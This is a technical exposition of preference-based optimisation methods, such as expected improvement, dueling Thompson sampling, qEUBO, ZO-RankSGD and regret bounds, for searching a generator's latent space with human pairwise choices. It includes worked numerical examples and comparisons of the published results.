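Expected improvement picks A, which is probably a little better than the favourite. The upper confidence bound picks B, which is probably worse but could be much better. If $\beta$ were below 1.2, the upper confidence bound would pick A too. Expected improvement has no such setting. Neither formula requires asking the person anything, so a program can evaluate thousands of candidates before it shows one.

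### Finding the maximum without learning the whole function

Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh argued in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (2007) that a search needs an accurate model only near the maximum. Someone looking for a lawyer's face doesn't need to know how much worse one unsuitable face is than another. The paper compares expected improvement with a common rule for learning a whole function, which always picks the code with the largest standard deviation.

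Brochu and colleagues first simulated 50 error-free comparisons on test functions of two, four and six numbers, with 20 runs for each function. On the two-number function, which has eight false peaks, expected improvement had a smaller average error after 20 comparisons than the other rule after 50. On the six-number function, neither rule got close to the maximum, though expected improvement came closer. They attributed this to the size of the space, and thought more than 50 comparisons would be unacceptable in a real application.

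Five people then searched for a target material among 38 possibilities, as a graphics artist might when choosing a surface. Each person saw a picture of a sphere made of the target material and repeatedly chose which of two other spheres looked more like it. After four fixed questions, one sphere always showed the material with the highest predicted value, and the rule under test picked the other. The computer chose the rule at random for each trial, and neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which it was. Each rule had 50 trials.

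| Rule for the other picture | Clicks to find the target |
|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 8.56 ± 5.23 |
| Largest standard deviation | 17.87 ± 8.60 |
| Random, spread over the space | 18.40 ± 7.87 |

For comparison, looking through 38 pictures one by one in random order takes 19.5 steps on average. So the largest-standard-deviation rule seems to have been almost useless here. Brochu and colleagues suspect that it kept choosing materials from the corners of the parameter space, which reveal little about the rest.

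The result is good evidence for concentrating on the maximum, but the task was easier than finding an imagined lawyer, because the target was on the screen and there were only 38 places to search. Brochu and colleagues found that fitting the kernel settings to so few answers was unsound, so they chose the settings by rules of thumb.

### Modelling the outcome of a duel

González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, fit a Gaussian process to pairs of codes instead of single codes. Its input is two codes side by side, and its output $F(a,b)$ is high when $a$ is likely to beat $b$. The logit formula turns this into a probability, and averaging over all opponents gives each code a score:

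$$\pi(a,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F(a,b)}},\qquad C(a)=\frac{1}{\mathrm{Vol}(W)}\int_W \pi(a,b)\,db.$$

A face that would win 80% of its duels against random faces has a score of 0.8. If the answers come from a fixed $f$, the code with the highest score also maximizes $f$, because a higher value of $f$ improves the odds against every opponent.

One obvious rule is to ask about the duel whose result is hardest to predict. But if the person likes two faces equally, the result stays at 50% however often the program asks, so the rule could return to the same pair again and again. González and colleagues use the uncertainty in the win probability itself, which shrinks as answers accumulate. Their best rule, dueling Thompson sampling, combines this with a random draw:

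1. Draw one random function $F$ from the model, and pick the code with the highest score under that function.
2. Pick the opponent for which the model is most uncertain about the win probability against that code.

Early on, the random functions differ a lot, so the first picture can come from anywhere in the latent space. As the person makes more choices, the functions become more similar, and the first picture is usually close to the current best.

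González and colleagues tested their rules on four functions with one or two input numbers, using five random duels followed by 200 chosen by the rule being tested. Dueling Thompson sampling did best overall, and Brochu's version of expected improvement did poorly. The simulated answers here contained errors, which may help explain why the result differs from the earlier study's. González and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to badly calibrated uncertainty. A rule that goes straight for a likely improvement depends more on the model being right.

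A model of duels can also represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single value function can. However, it needs twice as many inputs, so two face codes of 512 numbers each become one input of 1,024. The program also has to average over every possible opponent. The method is therefore a poor fit for a whole StyleGAN code.

### Choosing both images together

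A model of single codes can also choose both pictures at once. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, score a pair by the expected value of the better picture, the "expected utility of the best option". For two pictures it has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{EUBO}(a,b)=\mathbb E\big[\max\{f(a),f(b)\}\big]=\mu(b)+\big(\mu(a)-\mu(b)\big)\Phi(z)+s\,\phi(z),$$

where $s^2=\operatorname{var}[f(a)-f(b)]$ and $z=(\mu(a)-\mu(b))/s$. Without the leading $\mu(b)$, this is expected improvement with $b$ as the favourite, except that $s$ allows for the uncertainty in the favourite's own value and for the correlation between the two codes.

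In the earlier example, suppose the favourite's value is 0.5 ± 0.3 and all three codes are uncorrelated. Comparing the favourite with A scores 0.79, comparing it with B scores 0.68, and comparing A with B scores 0.82. The last score is the highest, so the rule leaves the favourite out and shows two new faces.

The score can be justified for the case where the person answers without error and only one question is left. After that question, the program will return the code with the highest updated mean, which may depend on the answer. If the program instead asked the person to compare the two codes it might return, the person would pick the better one, and the result would be at least as good on average. The program can therefore always find a best final question among the pairs where it would return whichever one the person picks, and the value of such a question is the expected value of the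 better picture.

The guarantee is weaker when the person makes errors. Under the logit model, the pair with the highest score can fall short of the best error-free question by up to 0.28, on a scale where a picture valued 1 higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it. This bound may be of little use, because a question is often worth less than 0.28. In the example, an error-free comparison of A and B would raise the expected value of the final picture by 0.12, from 0.70 to 0.82.

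Astudillo and colleagues also found a flaw in a common use of expected improvement, which scores both pictures only by how much they might improve on the favourite. A well-established favourite can't improve on itself, so the rule tends to leave it out. Leaving it out makes sense if the program measures values directly, since measuring the favourite again would be a waste. But if the program relies on comparisons, it then learns how the new pictures compare with each other and not whether any of them is better than the favourite. Astudillo and colleagues prove that in some cases the search never reaches the maximum, however many comparisons the person makes.

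They tested the rules on six problems with four to seven input numbers, using simulated, noisy answers. With two pictures per question, their rule did best on five of the six. For one problem, they collected 100 real comparisons of which animated particles looked more like fire, then used a model of these comparisons to simulate further answers. Choosing each question took 7 to 12 seconds on average, which is a long wait between swipes. A program could hide the wait by preparing a next pair for each possible answer while the person is still looking at the current pair.

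Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, remove the assumption that the next answer will be error-free. They score a pair by the highest mean the model would have after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is:

$$\mathrm{KG}(a,b)=P(a\succ b)\,\max_w \mathbb E[f(w)\mid a\succ b]+P(b\succ a)\,\max_w \mathbb E[f(w)\mid b\succ a].$$

The conditional means come from the exact one-answer update that Ryzhov uses. Errors in the answers can greatly reduce the gain from a question. If the choice is limited to the three codes in the example and the comparison noise has a standard deviation of 1, asking about A and B raises the expected value only from 0.70 to 0.705.

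Allowing for noise also changes which pairs look useful. On a test function of two numbers, the rule that assumes error-free answers found the right region and then proposed pairs of nearly identical codes close to the estimated maximum. The rule that allows for noise kept the two codes apart, on either side of the estimated maximum. The first rule came slightly closer to the true maximum, with an error of 0.0182 against 0.0191, but the answers in that test were in fact error-free. Wu and Gardner also tested their rule on six functions of two to seven numbers, with enough noise to make 10% of comparisons among the best 1% of codes wrong. It beat all the others on five of the six functions, and it remained competitive when they raised the error rate to 30%.

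For an image search, the rule with noise seems the better choice, because near-identical faces make for unreliable answers.

### Which image should the new one face?

Many systems choose only one new picture per question and pair it with an earlier one, such as the last picture shown or the best so far. The program could also choose both pictures jointly, as above.

The swipe interface of Nakashima and colleagues has the person compare each new face with the previous one, so they only have to remember one face and every swipe brings a new one. But if the previous face was awful, almost any new face will beat it, and the answer provides little information. An answer that the program could have predicted with 90% confidence provides at most 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit when both faces are equally likely to be chosen.

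If each new picture is compared with the favourite so far, the answer shows directly whether the new one is an improvement. The person can also see the search making progress and stop at any time. Late in a search, though, the favourite may win nearly every comparison, so the answers become predictable again. Anything that distorts how the person sees the favourite, like the badly drawn ear in the previous section, also affects every comparison.

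A jointly chosen pair can be the most informative, because the program can pick two promising faces whose appeal is still uncertain. It is probably also the most tiring, because the person has to study two unfamiliar pictures each time, and a face they liked can disappear from the screen for several rounds. An interface could reduce this problem by keeping the favourite visible beside the pair.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) compared all three options in simulations, using the EUBO rule to choose the new settings. The work was aimed at tuning robots, so the budget counted experiments rather than answers. The test functions had one to eight inputs, with ten experiments allowed per input. Comparing with the best so far reached a normalised performance of 0.85, and the other two options both reached 0.83. This difference is small compared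 with the spread of about 0.12 between functions.

The joint option tested two new settings for each answer, so it received only about half as many answers within the experiment budget. In an image search, a generator can make a picture in moments and the main limit is the person's patience, so the joint option would probably do better than it did here.

Menn and colleagues also counted how often a trial tested a setting from roughly the worst half of all settings. This happened in 18% of trials when both settings in a pair were chosen together, 30% when each new setting was compared with the best so far, and 34% when it was compared with the last one shown. If the same holds for faces, a person would see fewer bad faces when pairs are chosen together. Liu and colleagues and Rajagopalan and colleagues choose whole batches of images, which requires different selection rules.

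### Searching without a model: interactive evolution

The older way to search with a person's choices is interactive evolution. In Richard Dawkins's 1986 "biomorph" program, the user saw a set of slightly different line drawings and picked one to be the parent of the next set. The same method works on latent codes and uses no formula for what the person likes. The program shows several pictures, the person picks the ones they like, and the program makes new codes by adding small random changes to the codes of those pictures or mixing numbers from two of them.

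This is easy to program and works with any number of inputs, but it discards the rejected pictures and, with them, information about which changes made the picture worse. CMA-ES, a more sophisticated related method, uses a ranking of the candidates to adjust the size and direction of future random changes. It has to store how every pair of inputs varies together, so a code of 10,000 numbers needs a table with 100 million entries.

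### Stepping towards the preferred changes

Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, use the rejected pictures as well. Their method, ZO-RankSGD, estimates the direction in which the person's liking increases and moves the code that way. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw $m$ random directions $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_m$, each a list of independent numbers from the standard bell curve.
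2. Generate the pictures for the codes $w+\rho\,\xi_i$, where $\rho$ sets the size of the changes.
3. Ask the person to rank all the pictures, or only the best few.
4. For every pair that the ranking puts in order, subtract the direction of the worse picture from that of the better one, and average the results.

The estimate and the step are

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}(\xi_i-\xi_j),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\hat g,$$

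where $E$ is the set of pairs in which the person ranked $i$ above $j$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. (Tang and colleagues minimise $f$, so their signs are reversed.)

Suppose a code has two numbers, perhaps for age and hair length, and the current code is $(1,1)$. The changes have size $\rho=0.5$, and the program draws three directions.

| Picture | Direction $\xi$ | Code shown | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
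| 1 | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.5, 1.1) | best |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.7, 1.4) | middle |
| 3 | (0.2, −1.2) | (1.1, 0.4) | worst |

The ranking contains three ordered pairs. Their differences sum to $2\xi_1-2\xi_3=(1.6,2.8)$, because the middle picture wins once and loses once, so it cancels out. Dividing by three gives $\hat g=(0.53,0.93)$. With a step size of 0.3, the code moves to $(1.16,1.28)$.

If the person's ideal face is at $(2,2)$ and they rank pictures by distance from it, they would give this ranking. The step reduces the distance to the ideal from 1.41 to 1.11. Picture 1 was even closer, at 1.03, but the basic method uses it only to find the direction and then discards it.

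### What the theorem guarantees

Tang and colleagues prove that the average estimate points uphill as long as $\rho$ is small compared with the slope of $f$. They then show that after $T$ rounds in $d$ dimensions, with suitable choices of $\alpha$ and $\rho$,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{t\le T}\lVert\nabla f(w_t)\rVert\Big]=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{T}}\right).$$

The left side is the smallest slope at any code the search has visited. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, and keeping it the same when the code grows from 8 numbers to 512 takes 64 times as many.

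The proof assumes that $f$ is smooth, with limits on how sharply it curves and how high it can go, and that every ranking is correct. It guarantees only a point where $f$ is nearly flat. That point could be the best picture, a minor peak where every small change makes the picture worse, or a plateau. The theorem also doesn't show which round found the flattest point.

The guarantee also requires $\rho$ to shrink as the number of rounds grows, because smaller changes give a more accurate estimate of the slope. With a person, shrinking $\rho$ stops working once the pictures look the same. Under the probit model, if the typical difference in value between two of the pictures is $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, the person orders them correctly 84% of the time. If the changes are ten times smaller, this drops to 54%, barely better than guessing.

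Guessing does more harm in ZO-RankSGD than in a search with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process hardly changes its estimates after a choice between two very similar codes. ZO-RankSGD uses only the order of the pictures, so when a person ranks pictures they can't tell apart, it takes a step as long as any other, in a random direction. Tang and colleagues recommend using the smallest changes that people can still see.

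In simulations, the method also coped with moderate errors in the rankings. With error-free rankings on two functions of 100 variables, it beat CMA-ES and did about as well as a similar method that received the actual function values. A full ranking of ten candidates worked better than picking the best of a hundred. The simulations also covered functions of 10,000 variables, where CMA-ES was too slow to include.

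### Ranking pictures from Stable Diffusion

Tang and colleagues then applied the method to Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. They kept the prompt and the model fixed and searched over the starting noise, a list of 576 numbers in their setup. The denoising steps added no randomness, and small changes to the starting noise usually gave similar pictures.

The search started from a good picture chosen from several random ones. In each round, the person saw six variations, made with $\rho=0.1$, and ranked as many of the best as they liked. The program then tried several step sizes along the estimated direction, and the person picked the best result. The options included the current picture and the best of the six variations, so the search couldn't lose a good picture it had already found. If the current picture won, the person gave another ranking, and the program averaged the new direction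 with the previous ones.

After 10 to 20 rounds, the pictures had visibly improved. One had more accurate fingers and eyes, and another included the orange juice the prompt asked for. For comparison, Tang and colleagues ran 50 rounds with the person replaced by CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. Some of the resulting pictures were worse than the originals.

This shows that the method can run on a real image generator, but it is weak evidence that the estimated directions caused the improvement. Tang and colleagues ranked the pictures themselves and present selected examples. They also don't report comparing the method with generating the same number of random pictures and keeping the best. Twenty rounds of six pictures is 120 pictures, and the best of 120 random ones might also have had good hands.

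There is also a geometric reason for doubt. With six pictures and 576 numbers, a step based on a perfect ranking typically points about 85° away from the direction of steepest increase, where 90° would mean no progress. Moving to the best of the six, as in simple interactive evolution, gives an angle of about 87°. Using the full ranking is a real improvement, but nearly all of each step still changes the picture in ways unrelated to the person's choices.

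### Many numbers and few answers

Model-based rules make better use of a small number of answers because every choice stays in the model and affects all later estimates. They can also jump to a distant part of the space if the current region is disappointing. They suit a search with fifty questions and a handful of numbers (most of the tests above used eight or fewer).

If a code has 512 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, two random codes are typically about 32 apart. The basic kernel gives them a correlation of $e^{-512}$, which is effectively zero. Almost every unseen face then has an estimated value of 0 ± 1, so expected improvement and the upper confidence bound are effectively the same for all of them. A longer length-scale restores the correlation, but fifty answers are too few to determine which of the 512 numbers matter.

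ZO-RankSGD avoids this because it does not model the whole space. It needs little computation even with thousands of numbers, and it needs no kernel. But it uses most answers only once and stays near its starting point, so it is probably best suited to improving a picture that is already nearly right. Someone who starts with a teenager's face and wants an elderly lawyer would need many small steps.

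*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* combines the two approaches. It fits the usual Gaussian process to the comparisons but uses it only near the current best code. In one version, the program chooses comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the slope at that code, then steps uphill. Another version also estimates the curvature, and a third confines the search to a small region that grows or shrinks over time. In simulations, these local methods did particularly well on functions with many inputs and steep peaks, while the global rules remained competitive on smoother functions with fewer inputs.

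The local methods also tended to propose fewer poor candidates if they started in a good region, which would matter to a person who has to look at every candidate. But the slope-based version builds on a method that takes one measurement per input number at each step. A full StyleGAN code has 512 numbers, so a person would have to answer 512 questions before the first step.

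## How many comparisons a search needs

A full StyleGAN code has 512 numbers, but a person will answer perhaps fifty questions. A counting argument shows that fifty answers are too few to determine all 512 numbers, however the program chooses its questions.

### Counting the possible answers

Suppose the person's ideal picture could lie anywhere in the latent space, and the program has to find each number in its code to one tenth of that number's range. Cutting each of the $d$ ranges into ten parts divides the space into $10^d$ cells, and the ideal lies in one of them. Every answer is one of two options, so $T$ answers can form at most $2^T$ different sequences. The program returns one cell for each sequence, so it can't reach every cell unless

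$$2^T \ge 10^d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad T \ge d\,\log_2 10 \approx 3.32\,d.$$

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, and one decimal digit takes 3.32 bits. Finding each number in a latent code to one decimal digit therefore takes at least about 13 comparisons for a code of 4 numbers, 53 for 16 and 1,700 for 512.

A program can reach this limit in simple cases. Suppose the only number is the lawyer's apparent age, from 20 to 70, and the person prefers faces closer to 58. Offered 30 and 60, the person picks 60, so the ideal age must be above the midpoint, 45. Comparing 50 with 65 puts it above 57.5, comparing 60 with 67.5 puts it below 63.75, and comparing 59 with 62.25 puts it below about 60.6. Four questions narrow a range of 50 years to about three. Questions that work this well are much harder to find when there are many numbers, so the figures are minimums, not estimates.

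They also assume that the person never makes a mistake. If each answer is right with probability $p$, it carries at most

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, because the program can't tell which answers are the wrong ones. Dividing the earlier figures by this number gives the new minimums.

| Answers that are right | Bits per answer | 4 numbers | 16 numbers | 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
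| 100% | 1 | 13 | 53 | 1,700 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 25 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 70 | 280 | 9,000 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 460 | 1,800 | 59,000 |

### Why a real search can need fewer

The count assumes that only one cell is acceptable. A person who wants a lawyer's face would probably accept many faces. If a fraction $q$ of the latent space is acceptable, the minimum falls to $\log_2(1/q)$ error-free answers, regardless of the number of dimensions. The minimum is 10 answers if one face in a thousand is acceptable, and 20 if one in a million is.

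Many directions in the latent space may also make no difference to the person. If only 8 of the 512 numbers affect what they like, the minimum number of comparisons drops from 1,700 to 27, although the program may need extra questions to work out which 8 matter.

If a person's liking varies smoothly across the latent space, each comparison also gives information about pictures they haven't seen. Without smoothness, finding the best of the 10,000 cells in a four-number code would take a knockout tournament of 9,999 comparisons. A smooth function also tends to be flat near its peak. If liking falls with the square of the distance from the ideal, an error of a tenth of the range lowers liking by only a hundredth as much as an error of the whole range. The person might then accept an accuracy of one third of the range, which for 16 numbers takes at least 25 error-free answers, instead of 53 for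 an accuracy of one tenth.

### Comparisons get harder near the best picture

The table assumes that every answer is equally reliable, but in the probit and logit models reliability depends on the gap in value between the two pictures. As the search converges, the pictures become almost equally good and the answers become nearly random. An answer that is right with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ carries about $2.9\,\varepsilon^2$ bits, so halving a small gap cuts the information to a quarter.

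The program could repeat a question and take the majority answer. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the program needs nine answers if each is right 75% of the time, and about 270 if each is right 55% of the time. Repeats would probably help less with a real person, who may remember the earlier choice.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, worked out how this limits any search that uses comparisons. They consider functions with one peak that curve downwards at some minimum rate in every direction. (They minimise, so their functions are upside down.) Let $\hat w$ be the code the program returns. For at least eight numbers and a large enough $T$, the expected shortfall $f(w^*)-f(\hat w)$ on the hardest such function is at least

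$$c_1 e^{-c_2T/d}\ \text{ if all answers are equally reliable,}\qquad c_3\sqrt{\frac{d}{T}}\ \text{ under Thurstone's model,}$$

where the constants don't depend on $T$ or $d$. The first expression behaves like the counting argument, since each halving of the shortfall costs a fixed number of extra questions, proportional to $d$. Under Thurstone's model, halving the shortfall takes four times as many questions in total. (ZO-RankSGD's guarantee also has the form $\sqrt{d/T}$, but it limits the slope and not the shortfall.)

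Jamieson and colleagues prove the same $\sqrt{d/T}$ limit for noisy scores. They also give a method that uses only comparisons and has a shortfall of at most about $d$ times the lower limit. It picks one number in the code at random, searches along it much as in the age example, repeats each question until the answer is clear, and then picks another number. They thus proved in 2012 that, for functions with a single peak, comparisons and noisy scores improve at the same rate when the number of questions grows.

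### Regret

Preferences over faces may have many peaks, and the theory for more general functions usually measures regret. This is the total amount by which the pictures shown fall short of the best one:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f(w^*)-\frac{f(a_t)+f(b_t)}{2}\right],$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two codes in question $t$. If the best picture has a value of 5 and the program shows pictures with values of 3 and 4, that question adds 1.5. Regret therefore counts every bad picture the person has to look at, whereas someone making an avatar mostly cares about the final one. The two are connected, because if the average regret $R(T)/T$ goes to zero, the program must eventually be showing mostly near-best pictures. If regret grows as $\sqrt T$, four times as many questions halve the average. If it grows as $T^{3/4}$, halving the average takes sixteen times as many.

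In *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues proved the first upper limit on total regret for preferential Bayesian optimisation. Their program has the person compare each new picture with the previous one, as the swipe interface does. It picks the picture that could have the largest advantage over the previous one, considering every function that fits the answers almost as well as the best-fitting one. Its total regret is at most of order $(\Gamma(T)\,T)^{3/4}$, where $\Gamma(T)$ is the most information that $T$ measurements could give about $f$ under the chosen kernel. For common kernels this is worse than the limit for direct scores by a factor of about $T^{1/4}$. Xu and colleagues thought this reasonable, since a preference shows only which of two scores is higher.

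Later work showed that most of this factor came from the method and its proof. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) treats choosing the pair as a game between a leader and a follower. (A "bandit" problem means choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.) For each candidate, the program finds the strongest challenger, using a cautious estimate of the candidate's chance of winning. It then shows the candidate that does best against its strongest challenger, together with that challenger. The regret is at most of order $\Gamma(T)\sqrt T$, but the constant factor can be enormous.

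### The constant κ

The trouble comes from the flat ends of the logit curve. Its slope is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of the answer, and $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope that can occur. Between two equally good pictures, $P$ is 0.5, the slope is 1/4 and its inverse is 4. If values range from −5 to 5, the largest possible gap is 10. The worse picture then wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and

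$$\kappa=e^{10}+2+e^{-10}\approx 22{,}028.$$

This matters because the program must infer values from choices. Near a gap of zero, an error of 0.001 in the estimated probability becomes an error of 0.004 in the gap. Near a gap of 10, the worse picture would almost never win, so the program could hardly distinguish that gap from one of 12. Earlier proofs applied this worst case to the whole search. The regret limit of Pásztor and colleagues contains $\kappa^2$, which is about 485 million in this example.

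But a search can find the best face without measuring whether an awful one is 10 or 12 units worse than a good one. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, use this to remove $\kappa$ from the growth of the regret. In each round of their method, the person repeatedly compares the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. The method then discards every code that is unlikely to be the best, so later rounds compare good pictures only with other good pictures, where the curve is steep. With a budget of fifty questions, the rounds would have 8, 20 and 22 questions.

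The regret is then of order $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}$, as it is for the best methods that use direct scores. The improvement matters most for Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the kernel used so far. The exponents below ignore powers of $\log T$. The last column is for a code of 8 numbers and $\nu=2.5$, a common smoothness setting.

| Result | Limit on regret | Very smooth kernel | Matérn kernel |
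|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | $(\Gamma T)^{3/4}$ | $T^{0.75}$ | $T^{1.21}$ |
| Pásztor and colleagues | $\kappa^2\,\Gamma\sqrt T$ | $T^{0.5}$ | $T^{1.12}$ |
| Kayal and colleagues | $\sqrt{\Gamma T}$ | $T^{0.5}$ | $T^{0.81}$ |

Each question adds at most a fixed amount of regret, so the total can't grow faster than $T$. The two limits with exponents above 1 are therefore useless.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, extend the result beyond kernels to general classes of functions. Their program chooses both pictures at once by maximising

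$$\hat f(a)+\hat f(b)+\omega(a,b).$$

The first two terms are the estimated values of $a$ and $b$. The last is how much the gap between those values can vary among the functions that fit the answers well. It is zero if the two pictures are the same, so the rule favours pairs that are both promising and informative.

The main term in their regret limit depends on the slope of the curve at the best picture compared with itself, which is always 1/4. In the simplest case, where liking is a weighted sum of the numbers in the code, the limit is of order

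$$d\sqrt T+\kappa\,d^3.$$

The first term matches a known lower limit of order $d\sqrt T$, so no method can improve its growth by more than logarithmic factors. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion for Thompson sampling, which chooses pictures by drawing random functions from the model.

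### Why this doesn't break the one-bit limit

Comparisons can be as efficient as scores in these theorems, even though a score out of a hundred can carry more than six bits and a comparison at most one. This is because the theorems concern noisy scores and describe only how regret grows, leaving out constant factors.

In Thurstone's model, the difference between a person's two noisy impressions estimates the gap in value between the pictures with variance $2\sigma^2$, but a comparison reveals only the sign of that difference. When the pictures are almost equally good, the sign keeps $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the information about the gap. About 157 comparisons are then as useful for estimating the gap as 100 pairs of noisy scores. This factor of 1.57 doesn't change the growth rate of the number of comparisons needed, but the person has to answer 57% more questions.

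Scores have a much larger advantage when they are exact. Suppose liking falls with the square of the distance from the ideal, equally in every direction. With 16 numbers, there are 18 unknowns, which are the ideal's 16 coordinates and the peak's height and steepness. Eighteen well-chosen exact scores would give the ideal precisely, while finding it to a tenth of the range from comparisons takes at least 53 answers. But the face-rating experiment showed that people's scores are far from exact.

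The theorems' bounds are also of little use at fifty questions. In the weighted-sum case with 16 numbers and values from −5 to 5, the term $\kappa d^3$ is about 90 million, while the regret after fifty questions can't exceed 500 even if every picture is as bad as possible. The term is "lower-order" only because it barely grows with $T$. Leaving out logarithms and hidden constants, the $\sqrt T$ term would overtake it after about eight trillion questions. For the very smooth kernel, $\Gamma(T)$ grows only as a power of $\log T$, but the power is $d+1$, so with 16 numbers and fifty questions, $(\log T)^{17}$ is about 12 billion.

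These are worst-case guarantees, and the methods do far better in simulations, though the simulations are long by human standards. Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds on a set of 30 options, and their method had the lowest regret of those they tested. Pásztor and colleagues also ran 2,000 rounds. They found that on one test function with many false peaks, every method's regret at first grew almost in proportion to the number of questions. A person might give up during this period of exploration, but Pásztor and colleagues suggest that some such period is inevitable.

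### With weaker assumptions

Using a kernel requires fairly strong assumptions about the preference function. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that $f$ is Lipschitz, meaning that the difference in value between two codes is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Its method divides the space into cubes and compares random pictures from each cube with one fixed reference picture. It discards the cubes that do badly, splits the others into smaller cubes and later chooses a better reference. The cubes need a common reference because a 70% win rate is stronger evidence of quality against a good picture than against a poor one.

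The regret is at most of order

$$T^{(d_z+1)/(d_z+2)},$$

apart from logarithms. The zooming dimension $d_z$ describes the region of near-best codes, specifically how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover it grows as the standard for "near-best" becomes stricter. For a sharp, cone-shaped peak, $d_z$ is 0 and regret grows as $\sqrt T$. For a rounded peak, where value falls with the square of the distance, $d_z$ is $d/2$. With 16 numbers that gives $d_z=8$, and halving the average regret takes 1,024 times as many questions. Sharma and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better growth rate if the probability of a choice rises in a straight line with the gap. That proof doesn't cover the logit model.

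A large region of good pictures makes it harder to keep regret low, even though it made the counting limit easier to meet. Regret includes any shortfall from the best picture, so the program has to keep searching the region for that picture, even when the person would be happy with any picture there and could stop.

The method isn't practical for a person. With fifty questions and a 5% allowance for failure, its formula requires about 110 comparisons to assess the first cube. Sharma and colleagues tested it with 100 million simulated comparisons on a function of only two numbers.

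The growth rate can also worsen if preferences change during the session. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) allows a different single-valley loss function at every question. It shows that the total excess loss over $T$ questions, compared with the best fixed choice, is at most of order $T^{3/4}$ in general, and about $\sqrt T$ if the functions are both smooth and strongly curved.

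### How many questions people will answer

At five seconds per choice, 53 comparisons take less than five minutes, 280 take 23 minutes and 9,000 take twelve and a half hours. Researchers working with real people usually stop at no more than about fifty images or questions, or at 10 to 20 rounds of ranking with ZO-RankSGD.

These limits seem to be mostly judgements about people's patience, so they are weak evidence about when answers get worse. The avatar participants complained about nearly identical pictures, which is a more direct sign of strain. Such pairs probably take more attention than easy ones, and a search that is going well produces more and more of them.

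People also lose patience while waiting between questions. Xu and colleagues' program averaged 18 seconds per step on a personal computer for a function of 12 numbers. They consider this short because one intended use is adjusting room temperature, where each trial can take tens of minutes. In an image search, the same delay would add 15 minutes to a session of fifty questions, not counting the time to generate the pictures.

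If the generator is slow, the program can save time by reusing pictures. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) deals with cases where producing each candidate takes a lot of time or resources, and compares every new candidate with the previous one. Fifty comparisons then need 51 pictures, instead of 100 if both pictures are new each time. This would matter little with a fast GAN, but could be important with a diffusion model that takes several seconds per picture.

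Fatigue would also reduce the value of later answers. Suppose a person's reliability falls from 90% to 75% halfway through fifty questions. The first 25 answers carry up to 13.3 bits, and the last 25 up to 4.7. A program could look for such a drop by repeating some questions, but it would need many repeats. Two independent answers to the same question agree 82% of the time at 90% reliability and 62% of the time at 75%. Five repeated questions would therefore produce about four agreements at 90% reliability and three at 75%, a difference that could easily be chance.

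Even without fatigue, fifty answers at 90% reliability carry at most 27 bits. That is enough to find eight numbers, each to a tenth of its range, if every question is as informative as possible. At 75% reliability, fifty answers are enough to find fewer than three numbers that precisely.

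## Searching fewer dimensions at a time

Fifty fairly reliable answers can determine about eight numbers at best, so a search through a full StyleGAN code leaves most of the 512 numbers undetermined. One solution is to search only a subspace, a smaller set of directions in latent space. Some methods choose one subspace before the first question, while others choose a new line or plane for every question.

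### The directions in which codes vary most

Eight directions picked at random would make a poor subspace. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, tried this with a cat generator. When they changed a code at random along eight random directions, the cat hardly changed at all. They got much better directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points spreads out most. For StyleGAN, the procedure is short:

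1. Draw many random lists $z$ and pass each through the mapping network to get codes $w_1,\dots,w_N$.
2. Subtract the average code $\bar w$ from each.
3. Find the direction $v_1$ along which the results vary most, then the direction $v_2$ at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.

The procedure requires no labels or human judgement. It uses $w$ rather than $z$ because $z$ is drawn from a distribution with the same spread in every direction.

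A search in the first $m$ directions has only $m$ numbers to choose, $c_1,\dots,c_m$. To make a picture, the program converts them back to a full code,

$$w=\bar w+c_1v_1+\dots+c_mv_m,$$

and gives this code to the generator. All the directions left out stay at their average values.

For example, suppose codes have two numbers, the average code is $(1,2)$ and the first direction is $(0.6,0.8)$. A search that keeps only this direction varies a single number $c$, and $c=2$ gives the code $(2.2,3.6)$. If the person's ideal is at $(2,4)$, the closest the search can get is $(2.32,3.76)$, at $c=2.2$. The remaining distance of 0.4 lies along the discarded direction, so more answers can't remove it.

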